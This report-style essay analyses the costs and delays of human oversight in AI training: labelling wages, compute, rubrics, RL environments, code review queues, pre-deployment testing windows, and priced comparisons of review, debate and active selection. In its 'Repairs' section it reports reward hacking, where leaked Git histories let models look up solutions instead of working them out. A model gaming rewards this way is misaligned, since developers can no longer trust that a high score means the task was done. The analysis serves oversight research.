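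Platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals between 100 and 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). If a task takes three hours, the pay is about $5 to $25 an hour. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that some American workers also face low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work.

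The developer pays the vendor more than the contractor's wage. If contractors receive two-thirds of what the vendor charges, each dollar of wages costs the developer $1.50. An hour of work by the lawyer who earns $400 an hour then costs $600, and an hour at the $50 wage used in earlier examples costs $75.

### The falling cost of compute

The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a judgment, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. The token count fell by a factor of nearly nine but the cost by only a factor of three, so each token cost almost three times as much.

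Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. The decline may be slower on real work than on benchmarks, since small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. It may also slow if models below a certain size can't act reliably as agents.

After a year of falling prices, the $2,000 of AI labels in the first section's example would cost between $200 and $400. The saving would hardly affect the choice between the AI judge and $83,000 of human review, because the doubt was about the judge's accuracy. Cheaper compute matters more for methods that use a lot of it per judgment, such as long debates or repeated votes.

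A developer gets the full benefit of falling prices only if it uses models no more capable than last year's. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI was answering, points out that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them use longer outputs well. Unlike training, which is paid for once, longer outputs add to the cost of every use. A developer that always uses the newest model as a judge may therefore see little or no fall in the cost of each judgment.

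Researchers' use of AI has become a large expense. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to pay a software engineer for 20 hours at $120 an hour. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, which don't include contractors' pay. If the same ratio held in the first half of the year and Mercor made no loss, it spent at most about $154 million on running models, well under half of what contractors received.

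Hardware budgets are much larger. ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg story summarized by Aesop Academy (2026). Even the 2025 amount is about nine times the combined revenue of Mercor, Surge and Scale that year. But data centres last for years, and ByteDance can use them to serve customers as well as to train models.

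### When human data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. Their labelling figure is the combined revenue of major vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. Their compute figure is the combined cost of the final training runs of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

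The figures already given are enough to roughly reconstruct the cost of the six training runs. Scale's $870 million, Surge's $1.2 billion and Mercor's annualized $35 million at the end of 2024 add up to about $2.1 billion. Dividing by 3.1 gives about $680 million, or $113 million per run.

The two sides of this ratio cover different things, mostly in ways that make labelling look more expensive relative to compute. Vendors' revenue includes sales to companies that had nothing to do with the six models, as well as labels for experiments and later models. The compute side covers only one successful run per model and leaves out earlier research, failed attempts and the construction of data centres. A smaller mismatch makes labelling look less expensive, because vendors' revenue excludes what developers pay people who label for them directly.

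To see how much the missing compute could matter, suppose the final runs cost 100 units, so human data costs 310. Suppose also that post-training uses a tenth of a final run's compute, that developers spend 20 times as much on all their post-training experiments as on the last one, and that the final runs use a tenth of all research and training compute.

| Compute included | Compute cost | Human data cost ÷ compute cost |
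|---|---|---|
| Post-training in the final runs | 10 | 31 |
| The whole of the final runs | 100 | 3.1 |
| All post-training experiments | 200 | 1.6 |
| All research and training | 1,000 | 0.3 |

With these shares, human data costs more than compute in the first three comparisons and less in the last. The two costs are equal when the compute included is 3.1 times that of the final runs. Research use alone could bring a developer's compute much closer to that level. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day for 250 days, the total would be $600 million at list prices, nearly the combined cost of the six final runs.

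The ratio also depends on how efficiently a developer trains. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, writes that leading Chinese models cost perhaps a tenth as much to train as their rivals. A developer that spent a tenth as much on compute and bought the same human data would have a ratio ten times as high.

#### Two smaller cases

Zhu and Kang also compare data and compute costs for two individual models. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price, or 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that human data would still cost more than compute even at $10 per example.

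However, they don't know what MiniMax paid for its examples. The data would cost less than the compute at any price below $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1, or 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. A person can't write and solve a hard problem for $3.57, but a developer may be able to take one from a public collection or have another model write one. The calculation estimates the cost of having people make all the data, which may be far more than the developers spent.

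The post's estimate of growth is harder to accept. It estimates that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute, and attributes most of the labelling increase to Mercor. Mercor was too small in 2024 to have that effect on a market of about $2 billion. An 88-fold rise would also mean that the whole market was only about $24 million in 2023, but Forbes' figures imply that Scale alone had taken in over $600 million by the end of that year. The 88 may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

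### Rubrics, environments and checkers

When an expert rates one answer, the developer gets one label. If the expert instead writes down how to recognize a good answer, an AI judge or a program can apply those instructions to any number of answers. Software developers have long been able to test whether code works by running it. As 凤凰网 explains, a financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed grading criteria, known as rubrics.

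The out-of-work writer, whom the article calls Katya, joined several hundred people on one of these projects. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed everything that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

Writing a rubric costs less than having people judge every answer if

n > (B + M) / (h − c)

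Writing a rubric saves money when n(h − c) > B + M, where n is the number of answers it will be used on, h is the cost of a human judging one answer, c is the cost of an AI judge applying the rubric to one answer, B is the cost of writing the rubric and M is the cost of maintaining it. Suppose a writer on $45 an hour takes four hours to write a rubric or ten minutes to judge an answer directly, and the AI judge costs 20 cents per answer. With no maintenance, the rubric saves money if it is used on at least 25 answers. The threshold is also 25 for a lawyer on $400 an hour, because the higher wage raises the costs of writing the rubric and judging answers directly by the same factor. A training run that generates 16 answers to each question would pass the threshold the second time it used the question.

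These savings depend on the AI judge applying the rubric correctly and on the rubric covering what matters. If the expert forgot to list something, the model can do badly on it and still get full marks.

#### Simulated workplaces

A reinforcement learning environment gives a model tasks in a simulated workplace and feedback on how well it did them. Building one can take a lot of skilled work before any training begins. Foody says the team at Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

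EconoTimes found no separate estimate of what Chinese developers spend on environments, but a training guide published by Mercor shows roughly how much work is involved. Specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model completed on the first try rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. If each training task took four hours at $120 an hour, wages came to about $925,000, or $83,000 per percentage point gained.

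A vendor can also sell the same work more than once. ChinaTalk, a newsletter quoted by EconoTimes, reported that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standardized datasets offered to several buyers. Split among five buyers, the $925,000 would be $185,000 each. Novaknown reports that in China, the platforms that pay professionals by the task keep broad rights to reuse their work commercially.

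In a forecast for investors, Mercor projects that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. It attributes the rise to larger scale and a different mix of business. If the forecast is right, at most 44 cents of each dollar spent with Mercor in 2030 will go to contractors, and revenue will be a worse guide to how much new human judgment developers are buying.

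#### Repairs

Environments need maintenance because models find ways to earn reward without doing the task. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. Git stores a project's history, so these leaks may let a model look up the solution instead of working it out.

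Repairing two-thirds of Mercor's 1,928 tasks, at one hour each and $120 an hour, would cost about $154,000, or a sixth of the assumed cost of writing them. Finding people to do the repairs may be harder than paying them. According to CMLKevin and Sun, Chinese developers assign too few people to this work because project leaders would rather have senior researchers improve the models' capabilities and don't want to slow development.

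### Two thousand dollars a label

Some outputs are too long for a reviewer to read in full. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Training a model on human judgments of outputs this long seems unaffordable if it takes as many labels as ordinary RLHF.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that far fewer labels might be enough, because a model that has already learned people's preferences on short material may need only a thousand or so labels to apply them to long material. With a budget of $2 million, the developer could spend $2,000 on each label, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. That might provide good enough oversight without any elaborate scheme.

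At the rates that recruiters now advertise, $2,000 buys the following amounts of time, if the vendor keeps a third:

| Expert | Hourly wage | Hours per $2,000 label | Ten-hour labels for $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $400 | 3.3 | 333 |
| Physicist | $170 | 7.8 | 784 |
| Software engineer | $120 | 11.1 | 1,111 |
| Writer | $45 | 29.6 | 2,963 |

Greenblatt's ten hours is therefore about right for software engineers, but not for lawyers. None of these experts could read a million tokens in the time available, so they would have to search for the important parts or get help from a model. Greenblatt expects people who spend this long on a label to use a model by default, which would in practice make the expensive label a form of recursive reward modelling.

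The argument depends mainly on the number of labels. If the developer needs 10,000 labels, the same budget allows $200 per label, which pays for about an hour of a software engineer's time after the vendor's share. If it needs 100,000, the budget pays for less than seven minutes per label. Mallen and Belrose's evidence that larger models need fewer labels is weak, and Meta's reward models for Llama 2 were still improving after a million comparisons. Greenblatt considered experiments on this question important and surprisingly rare.

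A developer could also combine the expensive labels with cheap ones. In Greenblatt's version, one part of the reward model learns from hundreds of thousands of weak labels, and another learns to predict how the expert labels differ from the weak ones. At 20 cents each, 100,000 AI labels would cost $20,000, or 1% of the $2 million.

Greenblatt doubted at the time that anyone was labelling with this much effort. Developers have since moved in that direction, as Katya's tasks took several hours each. But four hours of work at $45 an hour costs $270 with the vendor's share included, far less than a $2,000 label would cost.

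### Spending and scarcity

The size of an expense doesn't show which resource limits progress, so Zhu and Kang's figures can't establish their conclusion that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue. If a developer can buy more of a lawyer's time at $600 an hour, the supply of lawyers isn't a bottleneck, and the high rate may just reflect what lawyers can earn elsewhere.

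Unfilled jobs and queues for reviewers would be better evidence of a shortage. 凤凰网 describes nearly the opposite for general writing work. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager announced a few days later that it was cancelled. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening. She accepted it, and the introductory meeting was set for 45 minutes after she signed. A company that can hire and drop people this quickly isn't short of them, although it might still struggle to find physicists.

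Spending also rises and falls for other reasons. Palazzolo writes in The Information that labelling companies' customers have cut back from time to time, and doesn't consider these companies absolutely crucial to AI developers. Scale took in about half the $2 billion of revenue it had expected in 2025. But Meta bought 49% of Scale that year, which gave rival developers a reason to take their data elsewhere, and Mercor and Surge kept growing. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

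Developers buy some of these labels for purposes other than oversight. Foody says AI companies want models that do "economically valuable work", and much of what vendors sell them lets models practise that work. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from Surge played a major role in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A rubric for legal advice can be used both to train a model to write better advice and to help a reviewer catch bad advice, and vendors' accounts don't separate the two uses. Staffing also indicates developers' priorities. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, while the six largest spend an average of $83 million a year with American labelling companies.

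## Delay in training feedback and in human review

Buying more expert hours and computing power doesn't always get developers results sooner. An agent that works ten times faster may wait just as long for a person to read its output.

### The limit on speed-up

Suppose an agent works on a task for 10 hours and a person then reviews the result for 2 hours, so the cycle takes 12 hours. If the agent becomes ten times faster, its work takes 1 hour and the cycle takes 3. The cycle is then only four times as fast, and review takes up two-thirds of it instead of a sixth.

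If the model's work takes M hours, review takes H hours and the model becomes k times faster, then

speed-up = (M + H) / (M/k + H)

As k grows, the speed-up approaches (M + H) / H, which is 6 in this example, because improving the model doesn't shorten the 2 hours of review. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

At the start, doubling the model's speed would shorten the 12-hour cycle to 7 hours, while halving the review time would shorten it only to 11. Once the model is ten times faster, doubling its speed again would save half an hour, while halving the review time would save an hour.

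A developer can keep the machines busy by giving each agent a new task while its previous task awaits review. The number of finished tasks then depends on how many hours reviewers have. One person who spends two hours on each review can finish four reviews in an eight-hour day, however many agents are working.

### Feedback on an older version of the model

Training has a similar problem. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the theory behind the standard methods assumes that every answer comes from the current version of the model. Meeting that assumption requires waiting for the slowest answer in each batch, which can leave most of the computing power idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some machines write answers while others update the model, but each update then uses answers from an older version.

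Older answers are less useful because the current model might no longer give them, so a label may correct a mistake the model has already stopped making. Training methods can compensate by weighting each answer by how much more or less likely it has become. If the old version had a 1% chance of giving an answer and the new one has a 4% chance, the answer counts four times as much. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that when the versions differ greatly, a few answers get such large weights that they dominate the update and make training erratic.

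*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides the lag into updates made while a model writes an answer and updates made while the finished answer waits to be used. Suppose version 10 of a model starts an answer, training has reached version 12 by the time the answer is finished, and the trainer uses it at version 15. The answer is five updates old, two from writing and three from waiting. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, allowing a larger lag slowed early learning, most clearly at the highest limit tested, eight updates.

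They discard some finished answers when too many are waiting, mainly those that have waited longest or that the model has drifted away from. This used 47.1% less GPU time than synchronous training, in which the machines wait for each other, and matched its results. Discarding answers wastes little when a program scores them, but it would waste labour if people had already labelled them.

#### How much lag matters

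Small lags seem to do little harm. *Part II* (2025), on the training system ROLL Flash, reports that training at asynchrony ratios of 2 and 8 reached about the same final accuracy as synchronous training. The ratio limits how far answer-writing can run ahead of training. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose result concerns the speed of early learning.

*DORA* (2026), on another training system, shows how easily such data can be misread. Answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for answers one update old, but the gap disappeared among questions of similar difficulty. Harder questions tend to get longer answers, which are more likely to still be in progress when the model changes. The comparison measures answer quality, which is only indirect evidence of how much a model learns from the answers.

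Larger lags do more damage. In *GAC* (2026), uncorrected training lost substantial accuracy at a lag of 16 updates and collapsed at 32, while a corrected version stayed stable at both. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that using each set of answers for 16 updates instead of 4 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested. Huang and colleagues' correction kept training stable even at a lag of 128 updates, and on a long task involving tools it matched the results of synchronous training while taking 40% as long.

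The number of updates is only part of the explanation, because the model changes more per update when the learning rate is higher. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both in a common training method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The machines writing answers received a new version of the model every S updates, which makes the average lag (S − 1)/2. The highest stable learning rate was roughly

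maximum learning rate = 2c / (S − 1)

where c is a constant that depends on the model and the set-up. Going from S = 9 to S = 17 doubles the average lag from four updates to eight and halves the maximum learning rate. Training may then need more updates, which uses up some of the time saved by not waiting. A lower rate can also merely postpone a collapse. Among runs that collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the number of updates before it happened, so a long period of rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable.

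These experiments mostly used automatic scores, which arrive almost immediately, but human labels would take much longer. At the largest Llama 2 model's pace of 330 seconds per step, an answer that waited an hour for its label would be 11 updates old if training continued in the meantime. After a day it would be about 260 updates old, twice the largest lag that Huang and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the size of an update differs between systems.

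A reward model avoids most of this delay, because it scores new answers immediately and needs fresh human labels only from time to time.

### Code waiting for review

Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that someone else can review before it becomes part of the product. Pull requests therefore provide a detailed record of how long AI-written code waits for human review.

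He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The company turned to automated review to keep up:

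| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of reviews with written comments grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. The typical reviewer therefore did about as much careful reviewing as before, although there was far more code to review.

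Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took 20% longer to reach a decision.

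The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure could miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

#### Public projects

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,860 public code repositories with both human and AI authors. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between 2 and 3 hours by early 2026. The median for human-written pull requests rose from about 5 hours to 8. Over the same period, the share of merged agent code that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12%. Some of the extra waiting therefore came from people reviewing code that they would previously have merged without review.

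Waits also vary widely between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. The mean exceeded 80 hours for Devin and Copilot, so a minority of their pull requests took a very long time to decide.

Longer waits did not mean more careful reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and second halves of the reviews by each of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Most of the extra wait was probably time in the queue.

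Yu and colleagues think reviewers grew used to approving agents' work, although the agents may also have improved. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These results are compatible with the fall in unreviewed code, since people can review a larger share of changes while examining each one less closely.

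Who reviews the code also matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person involved was the one who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human authors reviewing their own code was 21.5%. The person who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review.

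AI review tools don't necessarily help human reviewers keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Since AI-written code arrived, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Most of those who used AI for reviewing said it made them faster, but as a group they had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't use it. This doesn't show that the tools were useless, because people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to adopt them. Only 9% of those invited responded to the survey.

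#### Waiting for approval or reviewing afterwards

A developer can make an agent wait for approval or let it continue and have someone review the work later. Waiting delays every action, while later review adds costs only when an action was wrong. Suppose approval takes 8 hours and each hour of waiting costs $5, so waiting costs $40 per action. If 1% of actions are wrong and discovering one late adds $1,000 to the cost of fixing it, late review costs an average of $10 per action, and the agent should continue. If late discovery adds $10,000, the average is $100 and the agent should wait. This comparison fails when the damage is irreversible, because later review can't prevent it.

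### Testing before release

Some developers let outside organizations test new models for dangerous abilities before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists public information on how long these evaluators had. An AI model compiled the list, and a person spot-checked it. The list runs to April 2026 and includes only models with a published testing time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

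| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time available or spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
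| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing for most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, though its tests took only three weeks. The three business days for testing Claude Opus 4.6 were less than a sixth of the recommended minimum.

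Short testing periods before a model's release limit which tests evaluators can attempt. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop.

Releases have since become more frequent. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. One team testing four models in sequence, at 20 business days each, would need 80 business days, but seven weeks contain only 35. Three teams in parallel could keep up with that pace, but each model would still have to be ready four weeks before its release.

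Testing can also begin earlier. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI did not name any partners or terms of access. In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Early access gives evaluators more time before the release date, but the model keeps changing while they test it, so their findings, like labels on an older version, may no longer apply to the final model.

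### Delays that money can and can't remove

Adding reviewers shortens a queue, and the effect is largest when the existing reviewers are nearly always busy. If work arrives at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives

average time until a review is finished = t / (1 − u)

where t is the average time spent on a review and u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 30-minute reviews, a change takes an average of 1 hour if the reviewer is busy half the time, 5 hours at 90% and 10 hours at 95%. A developer who keeps reviewers fully occupied to save on wages therefore pays in delay.

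If a second person takes half the work of the reviewer who is busy 90% of the time, the average time to finish a change falls from 5 hours to 55 minutes. Since 1.8 changes arrive each hour and each finishes about 4 hours sooner on average, a second reviewer at $50 an hour is worth hiring if delaying one change by an hour costs more than about $7.

More machines can write answers faster, and better scheduling can stop them from idling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared two asynchronous set-ups that reached similar final performance, and the one with less idle time used less compute. Reducing delay therefore doesn't always require more compute.

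Money is less useful when one step depends on the result of another, as in successive rounds of active learning or debate.

Training reviewers takes time too. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues reported more subtly wrong code. In interviews, other developers explained that such code can pass its tests and fix the immediate problem while causing trouble elsewhere that only someone who knows the product would notice. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the product, hiring one today won't shorten this month's review queue, and teaching them takes up experienced reviewers' time. Of those surveyed, 62% said that reviewing felt less like an opportunity for mentoring than before, while 19% disagreed. A company that loses this way of teaching may later have fewer people who can review its code.

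Some effects also take time to appear, however many people are looking for them. One developer described an AI-written fix that changed how almost everyone saw their email, which the team noticed only after accepting it. He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 and 14 days of a merge, and they could not have known the 14-day result until two weeks after the merge. If a developer waits 14 days to see whether a change causes problems, the original cycle of 10 hours of model work and 2 of review becomes 348 hours long. Making the model ten times faster then shortens the cycle by less than 3%. Automated tests can predict problems earlier, but the developer still has to wait for some real outcomes to learn how reliable those predictions are.

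## One oversight task priced under four protocols

The published costs of critiques, debate and active learning come from tasks that differ in length, difficulty and pay, so they don't show which scheme is cheapest for a given job. An invented example allows a direct comparison. A developer has 10,000 long outputs, such as legal memos or large code changes, and needs to know which contain a serious error. It can hire 100 experts at $100 an hour and buy tokens at $10 per million.

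### Inputs and totals

The developer considers four protocols:

1. Direct review: an expert reads each output and gives a verdict.
2. Assisted review: a model lists possible flaws, and an expert checks the output with the help of that list.
3. Debate: an expert judges a debate between two models about each output.
4. Active selection: experts label 1,000 outputs in 50 daily batches of 20. A model chooses each batch after learning from the earlier ones, and finally judges the other 9,000 outputs itself.

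All the inputs are assumptions, including the wage, the token price and the number of experts. The first comparison also assumes that the protocols are equally accurate.

| | Direct review | Assisted review | Debate | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged by experts (assumed) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expert time for each (assumed) | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
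| Tokens (assumed) | none | 200,000 per output | 5 million per output | 2 billion in total |
| Expert hours | 10,000 | 3,333 | 833 | 1,000 |
| Cost of experts | $1,000,000 | $333,000 | $83,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of tokens | $0 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $1,000,000 | $353,000 | $583,000 | $120,000 |
| Elapsed time | 100 working hours | 33 working hours | about 10 working hours | 50 working days |

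Judging the debates takes 100 experts 8.3 hours, and the remaining time is an allowance for running them.

### How each limit changes the ranking

If money is the only concern, active selection is the best choice, at about a third of the cost of assisted review.

If the results are due in a week of five eight-hour days, direct review and active selection both take too long, so assisted review becomes the cheapest remaining option. If the developer can also get only 1,500 expert hours, assisted review is impossible too. That leaves only debate, which costs nearly five times as much as active selection.

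With 1,500 expert hours, the developer could do better by combining two protocols, using assisted review for about 2,667 outputs and debate for the rest, at a total cost of $522,000. One more expert hour would let it move four outputs from debate to assisted review, saving $92 after paying the expert. This $92 is the shadow price of an expert hour, and it falls to zero at 3,333 hours, when every output can have assisted review.

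A flexible deadline changes the choice again. Active selection costs $233,000 less than assisted review but takes about 46 working days longer, so it is the better choice if each working day of delay costs less than about $5,100.

The 50 days also depend on the batch size. With batches of 50 labels, as in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the task would take 20 days, and with five batches of 200 it would meet the one-week deadline. Active selection would then be the cheapest protocol even under both limits, but only if batches that large still cut the number of labels tenfold.

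### The token price at which debate becomes cheaper

Compared with assisted review, debate saves 15 minutes of expert time per output, worth $25, but uses 4.8 million more tokens. The two protocols cost the same when

token price = (wage × hours saved) / extra tokens = ($100 × 0.25) / 4.8 million = $5.21 per million

At that price, debate and assisted review each cost about $344,000 in total, and below it debate is cheaper. A higher wage also favors debate. With tokens at $10 per million, debate costs less than assisted review if experts earn more than $192 an hour, as some lawyers who train AI models already do. At the original wage, debate would cost less than active selection only if tokens cost less than about 35 cents per million.

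The developer could also use fewer tokens. At $10 per million tokens, debate is cheaper than assisted review if it uses fewer than 2.7 million per output. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, removing the rebuttals cut token use roughly in half without a measurable loss of accuracy. Halving the 5 million tokens assumed here would reduce the cost of debate to $333,000, $20,000 less than assisted review.

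### Unequal accuracy

A cheap protocol can become expensive if it misses more errors. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare AI systems by adding up running costs, the cost of delay and a price for each error, defined as the most the user would pay to avoid one. Leaving out delay, the cost of each output is

review cost + (share of outputs with a missed error × cost of a missed error)

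A more expensive protocol therefore becomes the better choice when it lowers the share of outputs with missed errors by more than

difference in review cost per output / cost of a missed error

The table gives this threshold in percentage points of all outputs.

| Cheaper protocol | More expensive protocol | Difference in review cost per output | Threshold if a missed error costs $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
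|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection | Assisted review | $23.33 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Active selection | Debate | $46.33 | 46.3 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Active selection | Direct review | $88.00 | 88.0 | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| Assisted review | Debate | $23.00 | 23.0 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| Assisted review | Direct review | $64.67 | 64.7 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| Debate | Direct review | $41.67 | 41.7 | 4.2 | 0.42 |

Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error. At $100 per missed error, misses add at most $10 per output to the cost of any protocol, which is too little to change the rankings. Skipping review would cost only that $10, less than any of the protocols. At $1,000 per missed error, assisted review is better than active selection if it catches at least 23 more of every 100 errors. At $10,000, catching three more is enough.

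*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, found a similar reversal. When a missed case cost 5 units, sending uncertain cases to people cost slightly more than full automation. It cost 19.2% less than full automation when a missed case cost 10 units, and 78.4% less when a missed case cost 100 units.

#### The price of a missed error

This price is hard to estimate even where there are good records. Zellinger and Thomson's calculation for medical diagnosis starts with an average malpractice payout of about $500,000. They assume one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, a real error behind two-thirds of lawsuits, and an error in one diagnosis in 100. This gives about $333 per error, though they also mention about $1,000. Neither figure includes harm to patients who don't sue. If a tenth of outputs contained errors costing $333 each, skipping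 review would cost $33 per output, slightly less than assisted review.

An average price can also hide a few very costly errors. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had experts compare AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Other experts rated the cases GPT-5 had lost, calling about 3% of them catastrophic and about 26% bad but not dangerous. If a bad failure costs $1,000 and a catastrophic one $100,000, the catastrophic ones account for 92% of the expected cost. In that case, the total number of errors a protocol misses matters less than whether it catches the worst ones.

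#### Less time to find errors

Equal accuracy is a demanding assumption when one protocol allows an hour per output and another allows five minutes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking with a formula from search theory:

chance of finding an error = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the number of minutes spent checking, and κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. If κ is 20 for an unaided expert, an hour of direct review (V = 60) finds 95% of errors. Assisted review can match this in 20 minutes only if the critiques reduce κ to 6.7, and debate can match it in 5 minutes only if it reduces κ to 1.7.

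Suppose critiques reduce κ to 10 and debate reduces it to 5. If a tenth of outputs contain an error, direct review misses errors in 0.5% of all outputs, assisted review in 1.4% and debate in 3.7%. Assisted review is then cheaper and more accurate than debate. Direct review is a better choice than assisted review when a missed error costs more than about $7,600, and a better choice than debate when it costs more than about $1,300.

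Reviewers may also check too little because they trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer of short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every wrong figure when told the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it checked on average seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the times given in its instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

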